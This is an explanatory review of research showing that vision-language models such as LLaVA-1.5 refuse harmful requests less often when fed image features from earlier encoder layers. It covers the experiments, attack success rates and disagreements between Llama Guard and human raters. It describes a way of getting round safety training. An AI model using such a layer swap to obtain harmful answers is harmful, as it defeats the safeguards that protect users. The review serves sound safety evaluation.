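# Does Safety Training on a Vision-Language Model's Final-Layer Features Protect Its Intermediate Layers?

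## How a vision-language model is built and where its safety training acts

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes text in reply. For example, a user can upload a scanned form and ask for its fields as a list. Most open models of this kind join two existing networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model, which predicts text. A small third network, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that fit the language model's input.

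Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. The image encoder has many layers, and during this training the language model usually receives the output of only one, at or near the end of the encoder. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, fed models the output of earlier layers instead and reported in *Unfair Alignment* (2024) that the models then answered harmful requests more often. Interpreting that result depends on how the model processes images and text, so this section follows one image and one question through LLaVA-1.5, the main model in their experiments.

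### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which takes larger images, has a better projector and was trained on more data. Its language model has either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The figures below are for the smaller version.

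The image encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) specifies the variant that LLaVA-1.5 uses: 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and input images of 336 by 336 pixels. This variant is a vision transformer, a design from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes the words of a sentence. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into patches $P$ pixels wide, yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Here $P$ is 14, so $N$ is 576, a grid of 24 by 24. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024. The encoder adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token,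 at the front of the sequence to represent the whole image, so 577 vectors enter the first layer.

Every layer updates all 577 vectors. The vector that a layer holds for one token (a patch here, a word or part of a word in the language model) is a *hidden state*, hidden only in the sense that it belongs neither to the input nor to the final output. A layer works in two steps. Self-attention mixes into each position some information from the other positions, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to its own input, and this addition is the *residual connection*. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with $z_\ell$ for the whole table of hidden states after layer $\ell$:

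$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is the self-attention step, MLP the feed-forward network, and LN a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range.

The plus signs explain why the layers are interchangeable in shape. Nobody can add a vector of 1,024 numbers to a vector of 768, so a network with residual connections needs one width throughout; *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, gives this as the reason for the constant width of the original transformer. Each of CLIP's 24 layers therefore takes in a table of 577 × 1,024 numbers and puts out another of the same size. Unrolling the additions makes the relation between two layers explicit. If $\Delta_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, then

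$$z_{23} = z_9 + \Delta_{10} + \Delta_{11} + \dots + \Delta_{23}$$

Stopping at layer 9 leaves out the last fourteen additions to the sum. The projector will still accept the result without raising an error because the table has the same shape, but its numbers may encode quite different things about the picture than those in the finished sum.

LLaVA-1.5 uses the output of layer 23, the second to last, which is its *default layer*. A single setting controls this choice in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, the setting is −2, counting from the end, and users can pass another value when running the model. A second setting, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes for the successor model LLaVA-NeXT, drops the class token, leaving 576 × 1,024 numbers.

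The published evidence suggests that Liu and colleagues chose the layer for accuracy. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, their model scored 90.92% with the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with the last. They guessed that the last layer leans towards global, abstract properties of an image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. The difference is small, and it is between two models that were each trained on the layer they were tested with. It therefore can't be used to predict what happens when someone trains a model on layer 23 and then swaps in a different layer, as in Bachu and colleagues' experiments.

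The projector, a two-layer network, then widens each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers (*OnceSelect*, 2026), the width that the language model, Vicuna-7B, uses for words. The 13-billion-parameter version widens them to 5,120 (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). Suppose the question and the fixed phrases around it come to 40 tokens. Vicuna looks up a vector for each, which makes a 40 × 4,096 table, and the software joins it to the 576 × 4,096 image table to make one of 616 × 4,096. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the image vectors "prefix tokens" because the language model processes them as more context ahead of the words.

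*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes in its description of LLaVA-1.5 that Vicuna-7B has 32 layers with the same residual design. Each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Since the image comes first, every word of the question picks up information from it as it passes through the layers. This is how an image, even an unrelated one, can affect how the model handles a written request. The model uses the last position's hidden state after layer 32 to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then chooses one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer ends.

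The whole computation fits on a line:

$$e_L = E_L(\text{image}), \qquad \text{answer} = \pi(P(e_L), \text{text})$$

$E_L$ is the image encoder run up to its default layer $L$, which is layer 23 for LLaVA-1.5. It outputs $e_L$, a table of image features. $P$ is the projector, and "text" is the user's request. $\pi$ is the language model, named after the reinforcement learning symbol for a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Here, the action is the next piece of text. An *early exit* uses the features from an earlier layer $l$, so the language model receives $P(e_l)$ instead of $P(e_L)$, and changes nothing else.

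### Which parts training changes

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model, meaning that they held the weights fixed, and trained only the projector to support image captioning. In the second they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with good answers. LLaVA-1.5 follows the same plan with 558,000 image-caption pairs and then 665,000 instructions. In both stages the model learns by raising the probability of the reference answer, one token at a time:

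$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The loss, the number that training tries to lower, measures only the model's errors in predicting the answer's tokens $x_i$. The image and the instruction serve as context for those predictions.

Many later projects save memory by using low-rank adapters, which leave a large weight matrix fixed and learn a small correction to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it is the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. Bachu and colleagues used rank-8 adapters for their safety training.

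| Training run | Image encoder | Projector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first stage (Liu and colleagues) | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage (Liu and colleagues) | frozen | trained | trained |
| *OnceSelect* | frozen | trained | adapters only |
| *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, second stage | trained | trained | trained |
| Safety training by Bachu and colleagues | frozen | frozen | adapters only |

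Saying that layer 9 of the vision encoder is less safe than layer 23 means that the language model refuses less often when its image features come from layer 9. Bachu and colleagues wrote in their first version of an unfair distribution of safety "across the layers of VLM's vision encoder", which is confusing if taken literally, because CLIP's layers do not refuse anything and this kind of safety training does not change them.

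### Two ways to train a refusal

Supervised safety fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the second stage above, with different data. The developer collects harmful requests, some with images, and pairs each with the answer the model should give, usually a short refusal or a harmless reply. Training then raises the probability of that answer, given $P(e_L)$ and the text. The method is stable and takes little compute, but because it teaches by imitation, training provides one good answer to each request and no direct signal about how bad the alternatives are. Developers normally mix in ordinary questions with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse too much.

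Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the fixed answer with a score. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual set-up it gives each response a number $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vision-language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. A further penalty, the KL term, grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of the original model, so the quantity to maximise is roughly

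$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the price of drifting. Without the penalty, a model can find odd strings of text that please the reward model and nobody else. Bachu and colleagues built their reward model on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, and trained it on a public collection of about 160,000 prompts with responses and human preferences. Their proposed repair, L-PPO, runs this procedure on features from a chosen earlier layer.

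LLaVA-1.5 had less safety training than the phrase "safety-trained" suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, while LLaMA-2-Chat also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had with ChatGPT and then shared, so it presumably learned to refuse by copying ChatGPT's refusals. The 665,000 instructions for LLaVA-1.5 cover visual questions, text in images, regions of pictures and general conversation, with no set devoted to safety. Bachu and colleagues acknowledge the difference, saying that only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 is safety-aligned, while Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision had safety alignment with images too. LLaVA-1.5 therefore learned to refuse from text and learned to use image features from layer 23. The claim that safety training on default-layer features fails to carry over to other layers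 fits Llama 3.2 Vision better.

### What "safety at the final layer" can mean

People use "final-layer features" to mean different things, which are easy to confuse partly because a vision-language model contains two deep networks, each with its own last layer.

One meaning concerns the source of the image features. The developer trains the model only with $e_L$, the features from the default layer, so using features from another layer creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it received in training. For example, a network that learned to spot pedestrians in daytime photographs faces a distribution shift at night. It may still work, but someone has to test it at night to find out. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector and the language model adapted to vectors from layer 23, so vectors from layer 9 are unfamiliar input even when the photograph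 is ordinary. Bachu and colleagues argue that the model loses refusals because early features combined with a harmful request land in a region of the language model's input space that safety training did not cover. This hypothesis could be wrong even if the drop in refusals is real.

"Final layer" can also refer to the place where developers compute the loss. Both training methods judge the finished text, which comes out of layer 32 of the language model, and it is tempting to conclude that they change only the end of the network. They don't. Training works by gradients, which measure for every adjustable weight how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and the calculation runs backwards from the output through all 32 layers. The residual connections help it along. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after language-model layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds, then

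$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} = I + \frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial h_{\ell-1}}$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the signal back undiminished, whatever the second term does. A refusal example can therefore change weights in layer 1 of Vicuna as well as in layer 32, and in the projector if the developer leaves it trainable. But the loss depends only on the model's final output, so a network can produce perfect refusals at layer 32 even if decoding its layer-16 states directly would produce something else.

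The remaining meaning is that the computation that determines whether the model answers or refuses might happen in the last few layers of the language model. The training method alone doesn't show whether this is true, because gradients reach every layer and may change some much more than others. Researchers have to test it by reading the hidden states at each depth, or by altering them and observing the effect on the answer.

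Bachu and colleagues' main claim is about the image features. Their experiment changes $e_L$ but still runs all 32 layers of Vicuna, so it cannot show whether refusal forms in layer 12 or layer 30. Measurements inside the language model could locate refusal exactly without showing whether it survives a change of image layer.

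## Experiments that feed the model image features from earlier layers

A direct test of whether refusals survive a change of image layer is to run one model twice on the same request and picture, changing only the layer at which the image encoder stops. *Unfair Alignment* reported a first round of these trials in 2024, on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025), a revision of that paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, added LLaVA-NeXT and two more sets of requests. Both versions report more harmful answers when the features come from earlier layers, but their numbers and claims differ a lot.

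### How a trial works

A trial starts with a harmful request in plain text, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon, and a harmless picture, such as a television or a city skyline. The two need have no connection. Nobody adds adversarial noise to the picture (small pixel changes computed to mislead the model) or a trick phrase to the text, which sets the experiment apart from most attacks on vision-language models. The encoder processes the picture but stops at layer $l$. Its output goes through the usual projector, the language model reads the result together with the request, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. In the notation of the previous section:

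$$e_l = E_l(\text{image}), \qquad \widehat{\text{answer}} = \pi(P(e_l), \text{text})$$

The hat distinguishes this answer from the ordinary one, which uses $e_L$. Bachu and colleagues call a run that stops at layer 16 ICET-16, and they name runs for other layers the same way. Their equation has the text symbol where the image symbol belongs, evidently a misprint. Since nothing else changes, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the image features.

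The judge for the main results is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to read a request and an answer and to classify the answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) at layer $l$ is the share of requests whose answers Llama Guard classifies as harmful. For a group of $n$ layers, the reported figure is the plain average:

$$\text{average ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{group}} \text{ASR}_l$$

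In LLaVA-1.5, the early group is layers 1 to 8, the middle group is layers 9 to 16 and the late group is layers 17 to 24. The late group includes the default, layer 23, and the layer after it. Stopping at layer 24 also gives the language model features that it never received in training, but it isn't an early exit.

The result would mean little if the swap broke the model. Bachu and colleagues stress that the answers stay coherent, and they print some examples with ordinary questions about photographs. With features from layer 21, LLaVA-1.5 agreed that a picture could show a hotel room and pointed to the bed, the desk and the chair, so it was evidently still using the picture. With features from layer 11, it gave a sensible account of why a white-roofed pavilion stood in a field. That is weaker evidence, because the question already mentioned the pavilion and a model without the picture might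 have answered in much the same way. Bachu and colleagues also acknowledge that exits from the early layers sometimes give incomplete or incoherent answers. The model seems to work more or less normally on late-layer features and less reliably the earlier the exit.

### The first results, from ten requests

For their small 2024 test set, Bachu and colleagues randomly chose ten requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests used to test refusals. The examples they print concern weapons, drugs and sexual harassment. They added a neutral ending such as "in this city?" to each request to link it loosely to a picture, then paired each request with each of ten harmless pictures from the internet. This made 100 pairs, or 800 answers for each group of eight layers.

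In LLaVA-1.5, the average ASR was 50.0% for the early layers, 46.6% for the middle layers and 21.4% for the late layers. Bachu and colleagues concluded that the late layers were safer. The rates are less precise than 800 answers per group would suggest, because the same ten requests recur throughout. If the model tends to treat a request the same way whatever the picture, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to a hundred, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The comparison between groups is somewhat more reliable than the individual rates, since the requests were the same for every group. But ten requests from one list can't show how the model handles harmful requests in general.

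Llama 3.2 Vision gave far fewer harmful answers than LLaVA-1.5, averaging 13.7% for the early layers, 0.4% for the middle layers and 1.3% for the late layers. One early layer reached 58%, so the other early layers must have averaged less than 13.7%. Bachu and colleagues suggested that the gap between the two models comes from Llama 3.2 Vision's safety training with images, which LLaVA-1.5 lacked. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, and a comparison of two models can't separate these causes.

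If the suggestion is right, it also weakens the broad version of the paper's thesis. On these ten requests, Llama 3.2 Vision's safety training seems to have carried over almost completely to the middle and late layers, and to have failed at a few early ones. However, a low ASR means only that Llama Guard classified few answers as harmful, and a confused answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

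One of the printed examples shows how this might happen. Given a picture of a television and a request related to illegal drugs, Llama 3.2 Vision refused in its ordinary state. With features from layer 5, it described the picture as a photograph of a person holding drug paraphernalia, neither refusing nor complying. With features from layer 1, it complied, but the printed part of the answer mostly restates the request as numbered steps. Bachu and colleagues present both as harmful responses, but the layer-5 answer looks more like a failure to recognize the picture, with the model perhaps basing its description on the words of the request instead.

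### The 2025 results, from three sets of requests

The ICML version kept the ten original requests in a set called "custom prompts". A second set, AdvBench-COCO, also takes its requests from AdvBench but pairs them with everyday photographs from MS-COCO, a large public image collection, such as a farm, a truck or a tennis match. The third set consists of red-team requests, written to probe what a model will refuse, from a benchmark named miniJailbreak-V28K. Bachu and colleagues held these out from RedTeam-2K, the related collection they used to train their repair. RedTeam-2K covers 16 kinds of policy violation, and its pictures include photographs, computer-generated images and plain visual noise.

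The table gives the average ASR by Llama Guard, in per cent, before any repair.

| Model and requests | Version | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, custom prompts | 2024 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, custom prompts | 2025 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, held-out red-team requests | 2025 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench-COCO | 2025 | 83.3 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
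| Llama 3.2 Vision, custom prompts | 2024 | 13.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the early layers have the highest rate and the late layers the lowest in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is 32 points on AdvBench-COCO, 27 on the custom prompts and only 5 on the red-team requests, where the middle and late layers are less than a point apart. The middle layers' rate is close to the early layers' on the custom prompts but close to the late layers' on AdvBench-COCO. Both of those sets draw on AdvBench, so the choice of requests and pictures within one source seems enough to change where in the encoder the problem appears to begin.

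The flat row deserves more attention than the steep ones, because the red-team requests come from outside AdvBench and are more varied. The row may be flat because many of these requests are milder. The examples that Bachu and colleagues print from the related RedTeam-2K range from breaking into a computer system to getting rid of a neighbour's noisy bird. LLaVA-1.5 has had little safety training and may answer many such requests whichever layer its image features come from, which would leave few refusals for an early exit to remove.

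Checking this would require the ASR at layer 23 alone, which Bachu and colleagues don't report. This is the largest gap in the published results, since the claim is a comparison with that default layer. The late-layer average can't replace the missing number, because it is consistent with very different values at layer 23. For the custom prompts, the average is 48.5%. If the model never gave a harmful answer at layer 23, the other seven late layers would average 55.4%, and switching from the default to another late layer would raise the ASR by 55.4 points on average. If the model gave harmful answers half the time at layer 23, the other seven would average 48.3%, and the same switch would make almost no difference on average. For the red-team requests, the second case would mean that an early exit adds only about four points to an already high ASR.

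### What the examples add

The printed examples show refusals that disappear after a swap. In one, LLaVA-1.5 refused to write a guide to harassing women when it received its default features, but complied when it received features from layer 10 or layer 19. The examples of the repair include what appears to be the same request and picture with features from layer 22, and the unrepaired model complied there too. Layer 22 is right next to the default. (The 2024 version labels the model's ordinary output "layer 24", perhaps because it counts the encoder's input as the first layer, so the true distance may be two layers.) The answers from layers 19 and 22 included details of the scenery, so in those runs the language model had taken in a good deal of the picture's content and still didn't refuse.

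This doesn't fit well with the idea that safety fades gradually as the exit moves to earlier layers. The example that opens the ICML version comes from layer 18, also in the late group. A few examples chosen to illustrate an effect can't establish how common it is. But they suggest that a small change of layer can sometimes turn a refusal into an answer, at least for requests where the model was perhaps already close to answering.

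For LLaVA-NeXT, Bachu and colleagues plot the ASR layer by layer on the custom prompts but give no table of averages. They show two example requests, one about a weapon and one about drug paraphernalia, each with a picture of cars. The model refused both in its ordinary state, but it answered the first with features from layers 10 and 11, and the second with features from layers 10 and 12. For Llama 3.2 Vision, they plot curves on both the custom prompts and the red-team requests. They describe these curves as irregular, with safety changing significantly between layers, a variation that the model's averages mostly hide. The irregularity agrees with the 2024 finding that a single early layer stood far above the rest.

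To check for excessive refusals, Bachu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 150 safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Before any repair, the model refused 8.4% of them with image features from the early layers, 2.7% with features from the middle layers and 2.9% with features from the late layers. Early features therefore came with both more answers to harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones. This looks more like a general loss of the ability to tell the two apart than the removal of a safety mechanism. However, the refusal count relies on matching set phrases, so it might include apologies from a model that was only confused.

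### Why the numbers rose between the versions

Between 2024 and 2025, the attack success rate (ASR) on the same model and custom prompts rose by 25 points for the early layers, 23 for the middle layers and 27 for the late layers. Bachu and colleagues give no reason for this in the paper.

The average toxicity scores for the three groups (8.24, 12.90 and 11.00) are the same in both versions of the paper. These scores come from a separate tool that rates how offensive a text is, and they depend only on the text of the answer. If the model had produced new answers for the ICML version, the averages would be very unlikely to match in all three groups. The most likely explanation is that Bachu and colleagues scored the same answers again with a different version of Llama Guard or different instructions to it. They had several versions available, since the 2024 appendix already includes results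 from Llama Guard 2 and 3.

If so, changing the judge shifted the results about as much as moving from early to late layers did. The absolute levels are therefore unreliable, so "75% of harmful requests" can't be treated as a property of LLaVA-1.5's early layers. The difference between early and late layers was more stable, at 29 points in the first version and 27 in the second, but it still depends on Llama Guard's judgments. Human raters ranked the groups in the opposite order on the custom prompts, with the late layers worst.

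### From "late layers are safer" to a blind spot in training

The 2024 version claimed that exits from late layers are safer than exits from earlier ones. The ICML version makes a weaker claim. Its abstract describes "an uneven distribution of harmful information" across the encoder's layers and a "certain set of layers" whose omission raises the risk. The phrase about harmful information is misleading, because a picture of a television contains nothing harmful at any layer. If the newer claim is read as being about the language model's answers, it fits the evidence better than the older one, which the red-team results barely support. The newer claim is also harder to refute, since almost any jagged curve would count as uneven.

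The swap cuts short only the image processing, and the language model still runs in full. The summary for general readers that accompanies *Layer-wise Alignment* therefore misdescribes the mechanism when it compares the swap to stopping a model midway through its reasoning, before its safety mechanisms apply.

Bachu and colleagues describe their finding as a "safety blind spot", meaning that training on one source of image features does not guarantee safe behaviour with other features the model will accept. They say they do not mean to present a new jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Their reading is the more sensible one, because someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't choose the image layer, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can choose it but could also retrain the model to stop refusing. The practical concern is for developers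 who take features from an earlier layer to save time, or combine several layers for accuracy, and assume that the old safety training still holds.

A limited search found no replication of the swap by another group, either on these models or on any released in 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026), compares layers in the newer models LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, but it measures how well a defence works at each depth and does not test early exits from the image encoder. The evidence therefore comes from one research group and three models, and it covers all three sets of requests only for LLaVA-1.5.

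## How harmfulness is scored at each layer, and where the scores disagree

Nearly all the harm rates given so far come from one judge, Llama Guard. Bachu and colleagues also scored answers with a toxicity tool, their reward model and three human raters. On the custom prompts, the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 rank as the most harmful under Llama Guard but the least harmful under the other three methods. Whether the early layers are the weak point therefore depends on what each score measures.

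### Three automatic scores

Suppose a test set has $m$ requests. Let $x_i$ be the text of request $i$, and let $y_{i,l}$ be the answer that the model writes when the image encoder stops at layer $l$. The attack success rate, the mean toxicity score and the mean reward at layer $l$ are

$$\text{ASR}_l = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i, y_{i,l}), \qquad \text{TS}_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} t(y_{i,l}), \qquad \text{R}_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(y_{i,l})$$

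Here $g$ is 1 if Llama Guard classifies the answer as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The toxicity score $t$ comes from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates comments for insults, threats, profanity and similar language. The scale used here seems to run to 100. The reward $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer. The figure for a group of layers is the plain average across its layers, as with the ASR.

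Higher scores are worse for ASR and toxicity but better for reward. Only differences in reward are meaningful, because a reward model is trained on comparisons between answers, and adding the same constant to every score would leave its predicted preferences unchanged.

All three scores measure the finished answer, not the image features from layer $l$, so a high ASR at layer 5 doesn't mean layer 5 contains anything harmful.

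### Why the automatic scores conflict

The average reward on the custom prompts is 0.57 for the early layers, −0.34 for the middle layers and −0.52 for the late layers. Llama Guard's scores put the three groups in the reverse order.

Bachu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing two kinds of answer. Llama Guard classified a short affirmative answer with no real content as unsafe, but the reward model gave it +0.167. A detailed harmful answer scored −1.33. If these are raw scores and the usual formula $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ applies, the reward model predicts that about 82% of people would prefer the empty answer to the detailed one when both respond to the same request, which seems sensible. Llama Guard only labels answers safe or unsafe, so it labels both unsafe. If early exits often produce a bare "yes", the early layers can therefore have both a high ASR and a high average reward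 without either tool malfunctioning.

The toxicity score has a more basic problem: it rises with offensive words regardless of how the answer uses them. Bachu and colleagues report that a polite refusal scored 42 because it repeated a request about sexual harassment, while "I'm sorry" alone scored 1.7. Every layer group of LLaVA-1.5 averages below 13, so one such refusal can raise the average more than a typical harmful answer would. Calm instructions for building a weapon, however, may contain no offensive language.

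In the 2024 results, average toxicity is a poor indicator of compliance, so it is of little use for comparing layers. Llama 3.2 Vision, with features from its middle layers, had almost no answers flagged (an ASR of 0.4%) and an average toxicity of 8.8. LLaVA-1.5, with features from its early layers, had half its answers flagged (an ASR of 50.0%) but a slightly lower average toxicity of 8.2.

Llama Guard also makes plain mistakes. Bachu and colleagues mention that it classified a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. Broken answers like this are more common in exits from the early layers, so such errors would raise the early layers' ASR the most.

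### What the human raters found

Bachu and colleagues asked three volunteers to rate answers from LLaVA-1.5 without knowing which layer's features the model had used or whether the answer came from before or after the repair. Each volunteer received the answers in shuffled order on a separate spreadsheet and rated 200 of them, giving 1 for harmful, 0 for not harmful and 0.5 for unsure. The human ASR is the average rating.

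The table shows these ratings alongside Llama Guard's, as percentages, before any repair. The last column is the plain average of the three groups.

| Requests | Judge | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom prompts | Llama Guard | 75.4 | 70.0 | 48.5 | 64.6 |
| Custom prompts | Human raters | 29.5 | 55.1 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| AdvBench-COCO | Llama Guard | 83.3 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
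| AdvBench-COCO | Human raters | 39.7 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 62.5 |

On both sets, the human raters found the early layers the least harmful. On AdvBench-COCO, Llama Guard and the human raters agree to within a fraction of a point on the overall average but differ by 44 points on the early layers and 30 on the middle ones, so checking a judge only by its overall average would miss these disagreements. Bachu and colleagues use the human ratings to support their repair, since the human ASR also falls after it, but they do not discuss the reversed order.

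A little algebra shows what kind of error could reverse an order. With all rates written as fractions, let $h_l$ be the share of answers at layer $l$ that are really harmful. Let $s_l$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f_l$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{ASR}_l = s_l h_l + f_l (1 - h_l) = f_l + (s_l - f_l)\,h_l$$

If $s$ and $f$ were the same at every layer, with $s$ above $f$, the measured ASR would always rise and fall with $h_l$. The judge's errors could shrink the differences between layers, but they could reverse them only if the error rates changed from layer to layer.

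If the human rates for the custom prompts are right, Llama Guard would have to be far too strict on early-layer answers and too lenient on late-layer ones. For the early layers, it would have to flag about 65% of the harmless answers to reach 75.4%, even if it caught every harmful one. For the late layers, it would have to miss more than a quarter of the harmful answers, even if it never flagged a harmless one.

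This calculation assumes that the rated answers are typical of each group, which is uncertain. The three raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, but their agreement doesn't show that the answers were typical. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, 0.89 would mean the raters agreed on about 95% of pairs of ratings.) Bachu and colleagues don't report how many answers each group contributed. If the 200 covered both test sets, all three layer groups and both the original and the repaired model, an even split would leave about 17 answers for each figure in the table. A rate of 50% from 17 answers has a 95% interval of about ±24 points, and two such rates would need to differ by around 30 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. The gap between early and late layers is 36 points on the custom prompts and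 25 on AdvBench-COCO, so it isn't safe to conclude that the late layers are the worst.

The evidence against ranking the early layers as the worst is somewhat stronger, because it comes from both the human ratings on the two sets and the reward model's scores on the custom prompts.

The claim that early layers are the most exposed doesn't distinguish how often the model stops refusing from how harmful its answers are. An early exit may remove refusals most often and still do the least harm, because a model working from features it can barely use writes less that would help anyone. Bachu and colleagues' accuracy figures on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, fit this reading: 24.8% with early-layer features, 47.3% with middle-layer features and 74.1% with late-layer features. This support is indirect, because a model can answer a harmful text request without seeing the picture.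 If this reading is right, the exits to worry about are those close enough to the default layer for the model to keep working normally, and several of the printed examples come from such exits. However, the human ratings have no separate figure for layer 23, the default, so they can't show that any exit raises harm above the model's ordinary level.

### How much ten requests can show

Sampling error comes on top of the judges' errors. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

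$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 independent prompts and a measured rate of 50%, the interval is about ±10 points. But if the outcome on the custom prompts depends only on the request text, $n$ is effectively 10 and the interval widens to about ±31 points, or from 19% to 81%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same request with different pictures, and each request appears with $k$ pictures, the effective number of prompts is

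$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For $n = 100$, $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is about 18, and the interval is ±23 points. Bachu and colleagues don't break their results down by request, so nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the paper.

Comparing layers on the same requests removes only some of this noise. In the extreme case where only the text matters, Llama Guard's 27-point gap between early and late layers amounts to fewer than three of the ten requests changing from harmless to harmful. Even if exactly three changed, all in that direction, this would be weak evidence of a real difference, because three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Adding requests would help much more than adding pictures, but neither would correct a judge whose errors depend on the layer.

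### Automatic judges and broken answers

The most relevant evidence on Llama Guard comes from text-only models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered the harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these answers as unsafe. After training on ARC, a set of school science questions, the share of responses it flagged rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

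For the smaller Qwen model, the flagged share also tended to rise with perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text. Garbled text usually has high perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that Llama Guard was mislabeling a loss of capability as a loss of safety. The same error could explain the early-layer results for LLaVA-1.5, although a lone letter is a more extreme failure than most of the answers Bachu and colleagues print. Measuring the perplexity of the answers at each layer would test this and take little compute.

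The same study compared harmfulness with compliance, using a separate evaluator to judge whether the model had gone along with the request. Compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores. In the smallest model, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose, so fewer refusals did not mean more harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check, with 6,642 human labels on answers from four text models under several kinds of attack. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but human labelers judged only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time. Voting among judges didn't solve the problem, because for some types of request they were almost unanimously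 wrong.

The title overstates the problem for everyday use, because the study labelled only flagged answers and so left out most plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. This limitation matters less for early exits, where half-finished or confused answers are the kind of hard case the study kept.

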